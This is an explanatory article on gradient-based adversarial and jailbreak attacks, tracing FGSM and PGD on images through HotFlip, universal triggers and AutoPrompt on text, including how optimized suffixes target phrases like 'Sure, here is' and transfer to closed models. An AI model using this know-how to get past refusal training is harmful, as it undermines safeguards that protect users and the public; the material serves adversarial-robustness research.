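# Gradient-Based Jailbreak Attacks on Language Models: From Image Perturbations to Discrete Tokens

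## How gradient attacks work on images, and why text is different

A gradient-based jailbreak attack is an automated way of finding text that makes a language model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker chooses a measure of how far the model is from answering, computes how each part of the input affects it, changes the input to reduce it, and repeats. The method comes from research on image classifiers, where it works with very little effort, but for years it was hard to apply to text. An attacker can slightly adjust the numbers that make up an image, whereas changing a text means replacing whole tokens (words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed list).

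### Adversarial examples, loss and gradient

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that a neural network could misclassify an image after a change too small for most people to notice. They found the change by maximizing the network's prediction error, and the same change could fool a second network trained on different images. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

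"Prediction error" here means the loss L(x, y), a single number that grows as the classifier does worse on image x with correct label y. The loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL, has one entry for each number in the image, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network. An attack keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it.

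### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry (+1, −1 or 0), and ε caps the change to any one colour value. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness) lets each value change by up to 8 levels. A value of 120 becomes 128 if its gradient entry is positive and 112 if it is negative.

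Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes are enough by starting with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the image has n numbers and the weights have average size m, then moving every number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. The total effect therefore grows with n, while the cap on each pixel stays the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so with weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 47. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and typically shifts the sum by about 0.12.

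The method also worked on real networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, though with a far looser limit of ε = 0.25. People can still read the digits easily at that limit because MNIST pixels are nearly all pure black or white. For GoogLeNet, a large photo classifier, they showed a picture misclassified with ε = 0.007, about the smallest change the image format can record.

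### Projected gradient descent

The fast method measures the gradient once, at the original image, and then bets everything on it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead, and measured the gradient afresh before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard tool for optimization under constraints:

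xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest allowed one. (The attack climbs the loss, so it is "descent" on the negative of the loss.) One round goes as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the current image and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate to get the gradient for every colour value.
3. Move each value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
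4. Clip each value so that it stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 255.

Step 4 is the whole projection. Because the limit applies to each value separately, clipping each value gives the nearest allowed image and takes almost no compute. Suppose a value starts at 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2 in pixel levels, and its gradient entry stays positive. The first four steps take it to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth would take it to 130, but clipping returns it to 128. If the gradient entry changes sign along the way, the value reverses direction, which cannot happen in the one-step method.

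Mądry and colleagues used these settings on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos, against a network they had trained on attacked images to make it resistant. It classified 87.3% of clean photos correctly. The fast gradient sign method cut that to 56.1%, PGD with 7 steps to 50.0%, and PGD with 20 steps to 45.8%. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs produced different altered images but very similar losses, so the team conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This reliability made PGD a default attack on images.

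### How far the gradient can be trusted

A gradient describes the loss at one point, but an attack moves the image away from that point. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this didn't matter because networks behave almost linearly, which is not literally true. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the claim on networks made of many linear pieces and found that the path from an image to its fast-gradient version is markedly less linear than a path in a random direction.

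But the attack only needs the gradient to stay roughly accurate over a short distance, and the evidence for this is stronger. Mądry and colleagues observed that for small ε the loss is often linear enough that one step works about as well as many. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed straight lines from images to their adversarial versions and found that the network's raw score for the target class changed almost linearly along them (a correlation above 0.9).

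There is now a proof for one idealized case. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, study convolutional networks (the standard design for images) with random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. The sign of the network's output decides between two classes. With high probability, three things hold:

- The output at the starting image is at most some constant a in size.
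- The gradient there has length at least C.
- Anywhere within distance 2a/C, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most C/3.

So the gradient keeps a length of at least 2C/3 throughout that neighbourhood. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least (2a/C)·(2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. A more technical version of the proof shows that a single gradient step is enough. The distance needed is about the length of the image vector divided by the square root of the number of inputs, which is close to the smallest possible. The proof is for random networks, which differ from trained ones, but it shows that the attack works because the output changes sign before the gradient changes much.

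### Pixels are discrete too

Text and stored images are both discrete, so discreteness alone does not explain how they differ. A stored pixel has only 256 levels, and an attack that computes with real numbers must round its result before saving it as an image.

Rounding hardly matters when the attack can change each value by up to 8 levels. It moves a value by at most half a level, a sixteenth of that limit. An attack can also avoid rounding by working on whole-number pixels and moving each by exactly 1 level per step, as Kurakin and colleagues did. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) measured success rates before and after rounding in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*. The fast gradient sign method's rate fell from 98.61% to 98.58%, and the rate for Kurakin and colleagues' method stayed at 100%.

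The same experiment shows when rounding does hurt. One of Carlini and Wagner's attacks looks for the smallest total change that will do the job, and its success fell from 100% to 10%. Their own figures suggest why. Against a large photo classifier, their average distance for a randomly chosen target class was 0.96, spread over 268,203 colour values, which comes to a typical change of just under half a level per value. Rounding to the nearest level can erase a change that small. Carlini and Wagner knew of the problem and had a repair: after rounding, search nearby images by changing one pixel value at a time. In their tests the repair never failed. (Changing one position at a time is a coordinate search, a rescue measure for images that becomes a main method for text.)

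Image attacks work even though pixel levels are discrete. It helps the attacker that the levels are ordered and close together, so level 121 looks like level 120 and has nearly the same effect on the network. The number of possible inputs doesn't explain why text is harder to attack. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) notes that the image classifier AlexNet accepts 256^(224×224×3) different images. That is roughly 1 followed by 362,500 zeros, far more than the number of short texts.

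### What a language model computes

Tokens have no such order. A model's vocabulary is a numbered list, and the numbers are arbitrary, so token 4,001 might be a piece of a German verb and token 4,002 a bracket. The model therefore begins by looking up each token's embedding, a vector of real numbers learned in training, and uses the embeddings for all further computation.

The same lookup can be written as a matrix multiplication. A one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the chosen token's position and 0 elsewhere, and multiplying it by the embedding table gives that token's embedding. The multiplication also works with other values, so the loss has a well-defined gradient with respect to the vector's entries, even though only one-hot vectors correspond to text.

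The model uses the embeddings to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) writes this as p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁…xₙ), the probability of token xₙ₊₁ after the tokens x₁ to xₙ. The model generates text by choosing a token using these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If the tokens in a three-token continuation have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the continuation has probability 0.18. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 1.7.

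A language model trained only on internet text will continue almost any text. Developers then train it further to decline harmful requests. This is often called "alignment", which Zou and colleagues point out is a narrow use of a broad word. Refusal training makes the model likely to begin its response to a harmful request with a refusal, but leaves a small probability that it will begin with an answer.

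*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an adversarial text input that gets a model past its safeguards to produce harmful content. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, inventing scenarios that misled the model. The automated attacks in the following sections mostly leave the request unchanged and add an adversarial suffix, a run of tokens that the attacker optimizes. As a harmless example, suppose a model has been trained to refuse to write poems about rain. The request is "Write a poem about rain", and the attacker chooses a 20-token suffix to raise the probability of a target sentence such as "Sure, here is a poem about rain".

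Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so these are white-box attacks. In the black-box setting, an attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Anyone can run a white-box attack on a model whose weights are public. Attackers can't run one directly on a commercial chatbot with private weights, so they have to optimize a suffix on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the chatbot.

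### What PGD takes for granted

PGD on images relies on five conditions. Images meet them so well that the formulas hardly show them.

1. Small steps exist. A pixel can go from 120 to 122. A token either stays or gives way to another, and there is no text in which a word is 90% "rain" and 10% "snow". Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, name this as the first reason why the image recipe does not apply directly.

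2. Projection is cheap and harmless. Clipping a pixel costs nothing and leaves the attack nearly intact. An attacker can also optimize an embedding freely and then look up the nearest real token, and that is cheap as well. It may not be harmless. The nearest token can lie far from the optimized point, and the gain can vanish on the way, as it did for Carlini and Wagner's smallest changes, only with much coarser levels.

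3. The gradient is accurate over the step taken. A pixel step covers a tiny distance before PGD measures the gradient again. A token swap jumps from one embedding to another in a single move, and the gradient at the old token may be a poor guide to the loss at the new one. It still gives a first-order estimate for every possible swap, which is where HotFlip, the first of the methods for text, begins.

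4. A norm measures how visible the change is. A norm is a measure of the size of a vector, and the limit of 8/255 per pixel is a limit on one. It stands in for "looks the same to a person". Text has no good equivalent. Guo and colleagues give the example of inserting the word "not", a change of one token that can reverse a sentence.

5. The loss is differentiable all the way to the output. A classifier's output is a list of probabilities, and the loss is a smooth function of them. A jailbreaker cares about whether the finished answer is harmful. The model reaches that answer by choosing tokens one after another, and then a person or another model has to judge it, so no gradient runs from the verdict back to the prompt. The probability of a fixed target sentence does have a gradient, which is why attackers use it as a substitute.

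Not all of these failures hurt the attacker, and losing the norm partly helps. Rando and colleagues explain that image attacks needed a limit because the right answer depends on the image. If an attacker turns a cat into a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. Developers want a model never to produce harmful content, whatever the input. A suffix of visible gibberish therefore counts as a success if it elicits harmful content, and the attacker can search all sequences of a given length without staying near an original.

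### The size of the search

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible 20-token suffixes. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 10⁸⁷ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10¹⁸ seconds.

Changing one token at a time requires far less computation. There are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 single swaps (counting the ones that change nothing), and testing them all at the same speed would take about eleven minutes. But that yields only one improvement, and a useful suffix may need hundreds. Much of the work on text attacks therefore tries to avoid most of these evaluations.

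Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, therefore describe the task as a combinatorial optimization problem, which means choosing the best combination from a finite but enormous set. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, cite a result that finding adversarial text is NP-hard even for convex classifiers, which are normally easy to optimize. NP-hard means, roughly, that no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. However, this result concerns the worst case. An attacker needs only one suffix that works, not the best of the 10⁹⁰, and the theorem does not establish how rare working suffixes are.

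### A toy model

A small example shows how the methods differ. An attacker has one position to fill and a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. Each token's embedding is a single number, e, and the loss is (e − 0.6)². The attacker starts at A and tries to minimize the loss.

| Token | One-hot vector | Embedding e | Loss (e − 0.6)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.36 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.01 |
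| C | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1.96 |

If e could take any value, the best value would be 0.6, where the loss is zero, but no token has that embedding. The best real token is B, which we can read off the table because it has only three rows. The methods in the following sections are meant for tables with 10⁹⁰ rows, where checking every row is impossible, so on the toy model we let them use only the gradient and the loss at a few points.

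## HotFlip, universal triggers and AutoPrompt: using the gradient to shortlist token swaps

Early gradient attacks on text stayed close to the image method. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Their program chose a word in a review and computed the gradient of the network's output with respect to that word's embedding. It then searched a 10,000-word dictionary for the replacement whose change to the embedding best matched the signs of the gradient. Changing about 9 words in an average review of 71 made the network misclassify all 2,000 training reviews.

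Matching signs discards the sizes of the gradient entries. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) keeps the sizes and uses them to predict how much each possible swap would change the loss.

### The first-order estimate

Ebrahimi and colleagues built HotFlip for classifiers that read text one character at a time, so its tokens are single characters and its vocabulary is an alphabet. Each position i in the text has a one-hot vector xᵢ. Replacing character a with character b at position i changes entry a of xᵢ from 1 to 0 and entry b from 0 to 1, so the swap is a vector v with −1 and +1 in those two entries and 0 everywhere else, including at all other positions.

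The dot product of the gradient with a direction gives the rate at which the loss changes in that direction. Here only two entries of v are nonzero, so only two terms survive:

estimated change in loss = ∇ₓL · v = ∂L/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂L/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾

The first-order estimate of how a swap changes the loss is the new token's partial derivative minus the current token's. Backpropagation computes these derivatives for every token at every position, including tokens that do not appear in the text, so one forward pass and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap. HotFlip picks the swap with the largest estimate because the attacker wants to raise the classifier's loss. An attacker who wants to make a target sentence more likely picks the swap with the most negative estimate.

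Most later work writes the same estimate with embeddings. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i, the chain rule gives ∂L/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ = e_b · g, and the estimate becomes

(e_b − e_a) · g

This form makes it easier to see that the formula assumes the loss changes linearly all the way from the old token's embedding to the new one's, with the slope it has at the old embedding.

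Researchers were still using the estimate in 2026. *CamoDocs* (2026), a method for planting misleading documents in the collections that language models search, uses it because exact scoring would take a forward pass for every token in the vocabulary at every iteration. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it defensively, swapping tokens in a model's output so that another model learns less from copying it.

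HotFlip can also insert and delete characters. An inserted character shifts the rest of the word one place to the right, so HotFlip treats the insertion as a flip at every place from there to the end of the word and adds up the estimates. It treats a deletion the same way, except that the characters shift left. Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the total by √(2N), where N is the number of flips, so that edits don't score higher just because they involve more flips.

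### Several flips in a row

One flip is often not enough, so HotFlip uses beam search to look for a good series of flips. At each stage, it computes the gradient at every text it has kept, scores the possible next flips, and keeps the few best resulting texts. The score of a series is the sum of the estimates for its flips, each made with the gradient at the text just before that flip. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient before every flip, as PGD does before every step.

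With a beam of b texts (b is now a number, not a character) and a budget of r flips, HotFlip takes O(br) forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring the exact loss of every flip would take O(brL|V|) forward passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| the size of the alphabet. For a beam of 10, a budget of 20 flips, a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, HotFlip needs about 200 passes in each direction, while the exact search needs 2.8 million forward passes.

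### HotFlip against a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on AG's News, a set of news items in four classes: World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology. The attack used beam search with a width of 10 and could change up to 10% of the characters. Each altered word had to be outside the vocabulary, so that it would look like a typo rather than a different word. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" changed the classifier's prediction from World, with 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, with 95% confidence.

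HotFlip counted an attack as a success only if the classifier chose the wrong class with at least a set confidence. At a threshold of 0.9, the attack still succeeded on more than 90% of the items. At 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. A greedy version, which keeps one candidate text instead of ten, did worse, especially at high thresholds. The changes barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% on clean items to 85.71% on altered ones.

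HotFlip was much less effective against a classifier that reads whole words. Swapping one word can change what a review means, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed swaps only between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and left common function words unchanged. Under those rules, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the test sentences the classifier had got right. The number is low largely because of the rules, which a jailbreaker doesn't have to follow, since a jailbreak suffix can be gibberish.

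The team also used the attack for adversarial training, to make a classifier more resistant. In this method, developers generate attacked inputs during training and teach the network to label them correctly. The table compares four classifiers by their error on clean text and by how often HotFlip's beam search fooled them.

| Training data | Error on clean text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
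| Clean text only | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Plus noise added to the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Plus random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Plus HotFlip's changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Noise on the embeddings follows the gradient too, but it produces vectors that match no character. Training on real flips helped more. That comparison favors HotFlip somewhat, since the test attack used the same kind of flip as the training. On the other hand, the training attack was the weaker of the two: to save time, it made all its flips at once after a single backward pass. Even the best classifier still failed on more than two thirds of the attacks. (Later work returned to embedding perturbations as a way to train large language models.)

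### When the estimate is wrong

The toy model from the previous section shows how badly the estimate can fail. The attacker starts at token A, with embedding 0, and tries to lower the loss (e − 0.6)². The gradient with respect to the embedding is 2(e − 0.6), which is −1.2 at A. Multiplying it by each token's embedding gives the partial derivatives for the one-hot vector: 0 for A, −0.6 for B and −2.4 for C. The estimate for each swap subtracts A's value, which is 0, so these are also the estimates.

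| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | −0.6 | −0.35 |
| A to C | −2.4 | +1.60 |

The estimate ranks C first by a factor of four, even though C is the worst token in the vocabulary. Between A and C, the loss falls to its lowest point at 0.6 and then climbs, but the estimate uses only the slope at A.

In this example, a jump of length d from A changes the loss by −1.2d + d². The estimate includes only −1.2d, so its error is d², which is 0.25 for B and 4 for C. The estimated gain grows in proportion to the length of the jump, while the error grows with its square. Because a token swap can't keep d tiny, ranking by the estimate alone will tend to favor distant tokens, where the estimate is least reliable.

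Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, make the same point about real classifiers. A first-order expansion is reliable only near the point where it is taken, and even synonyms can have embeddings that are far apart. They also point out that the expansion assumes a smooth function, while common activation functions such as ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, are not smooth.

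They then attacked a convolutional classifier by replacing up to 20% of the words in a text with paraphrases, and compared three ways of choosing the swaps. The first used the first-order estimate. The second measured the exact effect of every allowed swap and made the best one. The third, their own, used the size of the gradient to choose which words to replace, up to five at a time, and exact scoring to choose the replacements. The table gives the attack success rates.

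| Task | Estimate only | Exact scoring only | Gradient for positions, exact scoring for words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-news detection | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Spam filtering | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The combined method took about a quarter of the time of exact scoring and also succeeded more often. Lei and colleagues give a reason for the higher success rate that is partly specific to their experiment. Their classifier kept some random noise switched on during the test, which could hide the effect of changing one word but not of changing five. The gap between the first column and the others is the more useful result, because it shows that the estimate alone, though fast, was a poor guide to which word to use.

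In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) measured how much exact checking adds to HotFlip by counting the character flips needed to get a toxic sentence past a toxic-comment detector. Random search needed 56.0 flips on average, while HotFlip needed 13.8 with a beam of one and 4.5 with a beam of ten. A variant called HotFlip+ uses the gradient to discard unpromising flips, then runs the model on the rest, because the gradient's estimate "is not guaranteed to be correct". It needed 3.2 flips with a beam of three, though each flip took about four times as long as with HotFlip's beam of ten. Most of the improvement over random search therefore came from the gradient and the beam, and exact checking cut the number of flips by roughly another quarter.

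### Universal triggers: shortlist first, then check

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used this combination to find universal triggers. HotFlip alters one text at a time, whereas a universal trigger is a single short sequence of tokens that produces the attacker's chosen output when placed in front of any input of a certain kind. Whoever finds one can share it with people who have no access to the model and no knowledge of gradients.

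In symbols, the attacker looks for the trigger t_adv that minimizes the average loss over texts t from a dataset 𝒯:

min over t_adv of E_{t∼𝒯} [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

Here f is the model, ỹ is the output the attacker wants, and the semicolon means that the trigger and the text stand one after the other. The search works like this:

1. Start with a filler trigger, such as "the the the", and put it in front of every text in a batch.
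2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and average the gradient over the batch at each trigger position.
3. At each position, compute the first-order estimate for every token in the vocabulary and keep the k tokens with the most negative values.
4. Go through the positions from left to right. Try each of the k tokens, measure the actual loss on the batch, and keep the best trigger or the best few.
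5. Repeat with a new batch.

Step 3 takes one dot product per vocabulary token, which Wallace and colleagues found required less computation than a forward pass for every model they attacked. Step 4 requires the most computation, and the amount grows with k. For GPT-2, they used six trigger tokens, k = 100 and a beam of one, so each round tested 600 triggers. Testing all 50,257 vocabulary tokens at each position would have taken about 300,000 tests per round. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the method as a hybrid that combines the speed of the gradient with the accuracy of direct checking.

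In the toy model, a shortlist of two contains C and B. Exact scoring gives C a loss of 1.96 and B a loss of 0.01, so the search picks B, the right answer. A shortlist of one contains only C, so the attacker would find no improvement. Wallace and colleagues saw the same effect on a larger scale, where testing more candidates greatly improved their attack on a sentiment classifier. A wider beam added little against the classifier but helped considerably against models that answer questions about a text.

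Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested how well the gradient estimate shortlists token swaps on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. They searched for text that strongly activates particular features inside the model, so their loss differs from a jailbreak loss, but they ranked swaps with the same estimate. They sampled swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and checked which ones helped. The helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranks, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top.

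The estimate also missed good swaps. When Cardoso and colleagues took candidates from the model's own predictions instead, many of the useful ones had poor estimates, and those ranked lowest were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. All this suggests that the estimate is too noisy to identify the best swap but good enough to choose which tokens to test.

### What the triggers did

The most dramatic result was on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. When Wallace and colleagues put one word in front of the second sentence, accuracy fell from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first.

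They had computed the gradients on two models and kept a third out of the search. The trigger words transferred to the third model, where each of the five best cut accuracy on those same pairs from 90.88% to about 1% or less. The triggers were much less effective on contradictory pairs, where the three models lost only 8 to 19 percentage points.

But much of this success comes from the dataset. Certain words in SNLI occur mostly with one label, and the classifiers had learned to rely on them. Wallace and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they are associated with the "contradiction" label, which takes only counting and no gradient, and tried three from the top of the list. One model's accuracy on the pairs above fell to between 1.45% and 3.77%, so a gradient search is hardly necessary to exploit this weakness. The weakness also helps explain the transfer, since all three models were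 trained on the same data.

Counting was much less effective on SQuAD, where a model answers a question by marking a span of words in a paragraph. For "where" questions, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model answer "new york" whatever the paragraph was about. Inserting those two words alone worked 16.9% of the time. Surrounding them with words chosen by counting raised the success rate to 19.9%, and using words chosen by the gradient search instead raised it to 46.7%.

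Transfer was weaker here as well, with the same trigger working 5.9% to 9.4% of the time on three other models. When the team searched for a trigger using two copies of the original model, trained from different random starting points, success rose from 5.9% to 30.7% on one of the three but dropped slightly on another.

The GPT-2 experiment comes closest to a jailbreak. Wallace and colleagues wrote thirty short racist statements as targets and searched for six tokens that made GPT-2 likely to produce similar text. The trigger was nonsense, yet 63 of 100 samples that followed it were explicitly racist. One of its tokens named a group of people, but that token alone led to explicit racism in only 2 of 100 samples. The full trigger also worked on a version of GPT-2 about three times as large, which the search had not used, where 58 of 100 samples were explicitly racist. GPT-2 had no refusal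 training for the trigger to overcome, but the other main parts of a jailbreak attack were in place by 2019: nonsense tokens, a set of target texts, a gradient shortlist and transfer to another model.

### Small steps and the nearest token

Wallace and colleagues also tried the more obvious adaptation of PGD, which takes a small step in embedding space, from e to e − αg, and then projects to the nearest real token. They found that the linear estimate converged faster and used it in all their experiments.

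The toy model shows one way projection can fail. With step size α = 0.1, the first step moves the embedding from 0 to 0.12. The nearest token is still A, so projection returns the embedding to 0. The gradient at A hasn't changed, so every later step repeats the first and the attack never leaves A.

A larger step would work here. Any α above about 0.21 takes the step past 0.25, the halfway point between A and B, so it lands on B. If α is above about 1.04, the step also passes 1.25, the halfway point between B and C, and lands on C instead. The attacker therefore has to match the step size to the gaps between tokens. In a real model those gaps vary by token and direction, so one step size may not suit them all.

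One could also wait until the end to project. This works in the toy model, where the embedding settles at 0.6 and the nearest token is B. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, tried it on a news summarization model to force chosen keywords into the summary. They optimized the embeddings freely and then replaced each one with the nearest word. All 100 attempts failed. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the number of dimensions, because in a space with hundreds of them, even the nearest word can be far from the optimized point. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) points out another problem, which is that the approach moves every embedding in the text at once, so it replaces every word and produces incoherent text.

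Cheng and colleagues still projected onto tokens after every step, but they added two penalties to the loss, one for straying far from the nearest real embedding and one for changing many words. With these penalties, which image attacks did not need, the attack often succeeded after changing fewer than three words.

### Tokens that do not survive as text

Even after exact re-scoring, the model may not receive the tokens the attacker optimized. The search works on token numbers, but a user types text, which a program called a tokenizer splits into tokens. Many models use byte pair encoding, which gives frequent strings their own tokens and splits rarer ones into pieces. Suppose a search finds the token "sun" followed by the token "flower". Written out, they form "sunflower", and if the vocabulary has a token for the whole word, the tokenizer will use that instead. The model then receives a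 single token with a different embedding, so the measured loss no longer applies.

Wallace and colleagues dealt with this by converting the trigger back to text and retokenizing it after each replacement. They found that the problem rarely affected the search, which they attributed to their short triggers, usually three to six tokens. A 20-token suffix has more chances for a mismatch because it has 19 internal boundaries where tokens might merge or split differently, compared with five in a six-token trigger.

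### AutoPrompt: the same search for a different purpose

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AUTOPROMPT*, used the trigger search to find out what BERT and RoBERTa, language models trained to fill in blanks, have already learned. To test whether such a model can classify a film review as positive or negative, AutoPrompt puts the review in a template with a few trigger tokens and a blank at the end. Some words that could fill the blank count as "positive" and others as "negative", and the model's answer is whichever group gets more probability.

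The trigger tokens are the same for every review. For the token at position j, AutoPrompt ranks each candidate w by

e_w · ∇ log p(y | prompt)

where y is the correct label and the gradient is taken at the embedding of the current token. This is the estimate from before with the sign reversed, since the aim is now to raise a probability. The current token's own term is missing because it is the same for all candidates and cannot affect their order. AutoPrompt keeps the top k, runs the model once with each, and retains the best. It draws up the shortlist on one batch of examples and tests it on another, which makes it less likely that a token wins by suiting one batch.

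On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with AutoPrompt's tokens and 85.2% with a prompt the team wrote by hand. For BERT, the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%. The best prompt for RoBERTa made no grammatical sense. AutoPrompt does not change the model's weights, and retraining RoBERTa's weights for the task gives a higher accuracy of 96.7%.

The search also improved factual recall. BERT ranked the right answer first for 43.3% of the factual statements it was given to complete, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier method that used a single prompt. For this test, Shin and colleagues kept the trigger free of proper nouns and any token that was an answer in the training data, so that the search couldn't write common answers into the prompt.

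AutoPrompt treats a prompt's score as a lower bound on what a model knows, because a better prompt might bring out more. The search uses labeled examples, so the chosen tokens may carry some information from them. But a handful of tokens can't hold much, so most of the ability must come from the model. Jailbreaks also depend on abilities the model already has, since a suffix doesn't teach it how to answer a request.

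AutoPrompt works on one position at a time. Greedy coordinate gradient, a 2023 suffix attack, also uses shortlists, but it builds one for every position before testing any swap, as the algorithm in *Talking Nonsense* (2024) shows.

### What a greedy search can guarantee

Shin and colleagues acknowledge that AutoPrompt is sometimes brittle, and attribute this to its greedy search, which picks the best swap at each step without accounting for later swaps. Lei and colleagues studied how far such a search can fall short of the best possible attack.

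They prove the NP-hardness mentioned in the previous section using the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up exactly to a target W. Each number becomes a word whose embedding is that number, and each word has one permitted replacement, with embedding 0. The attacker tries to bring the sum of the embeddings as close as possible to W. With the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and a target of 12, the best attack keeps 3 and 9 and replaces 5. Anyone who could always find the best attack quickly could solve every subset-sum problem quickly, and no known algorithm does that. The attacker is only minimizing a squared distance, so the difficulty comes entirely from having to keep or replace each word as a whole.

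The good news depends on a property called submodularity, which means diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the highest score the attacker can reach by changing only the positions in the set S. The function is submodular if, whenever S is contained in a larger set T, adding a new position s helps S at least as much as it helps T:

f(S ∪ {s}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {s}) − f(T)

If f has this property, a classical theorem applies. A greedy search that adds the best position at each step achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest increase possible with the same number of changes. (The theorem also requires that allowing more changes never lowers the best score, which is automatic, since the attacker can leave any word as it is.)

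Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two kinds of classifier, under strict conditions:

- For a convolutional network, which looks at short windows of words, the windows must not overlap and the final weights must not be negative. The network has no dropout (random switching-off of units) and no softmax, the usual last step that turns scores into probabilities. The attacker may use only replacements that do not lower the response of any of the network's filters.
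- For a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, the memory carried from word to word must be a single number. The recurrent and output weights must be positive, and the activation function must be non-decreasing and concave, so that it never gets steeper.

Neither theorem covers transformers, the architecture behind the large language models that people try to jailbreak. Lei and colleagues' experiments also fall outside the theorems' conditions, because their convolutional classifier ran with dropout. There is also reason to doubt that token sequences have diminishing returns, since two tokens may be useless apart and effective together, like two halves of a word. The second token then helps more once the first is in place, which is the opposite of submodularity. A greedy search that needs an immediate gain will add neither token.

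Cardoso and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B support this doubt. When they ran greedy coordinate gradient several times from the same prompt, varying only the random choices, the gap between the best and worst final activations was typically 20% of the highest activation found in ordinary text. Starting from a prompt written by the model led to a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. If greedy search reliably came close to the best possible result, the random choices and the starting text would not matter this much.

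## GBDA and PEZ: optimizing a continuous stand-in and rounding it to tokens

HotFlip and its successors always work with actual text and use the gradient to choose which swaps to test. GBDA (2021) and PEZ (2023) are closer to the image method because they run gradient descent on continuous numbers that stand in for the text, and round those numbers to get tokens. They can adjust every position at once, without shortlisting or testing candidates at each step. But the numbers can reach a low loss that no actual text has, in which case rounding them loses the improvement.

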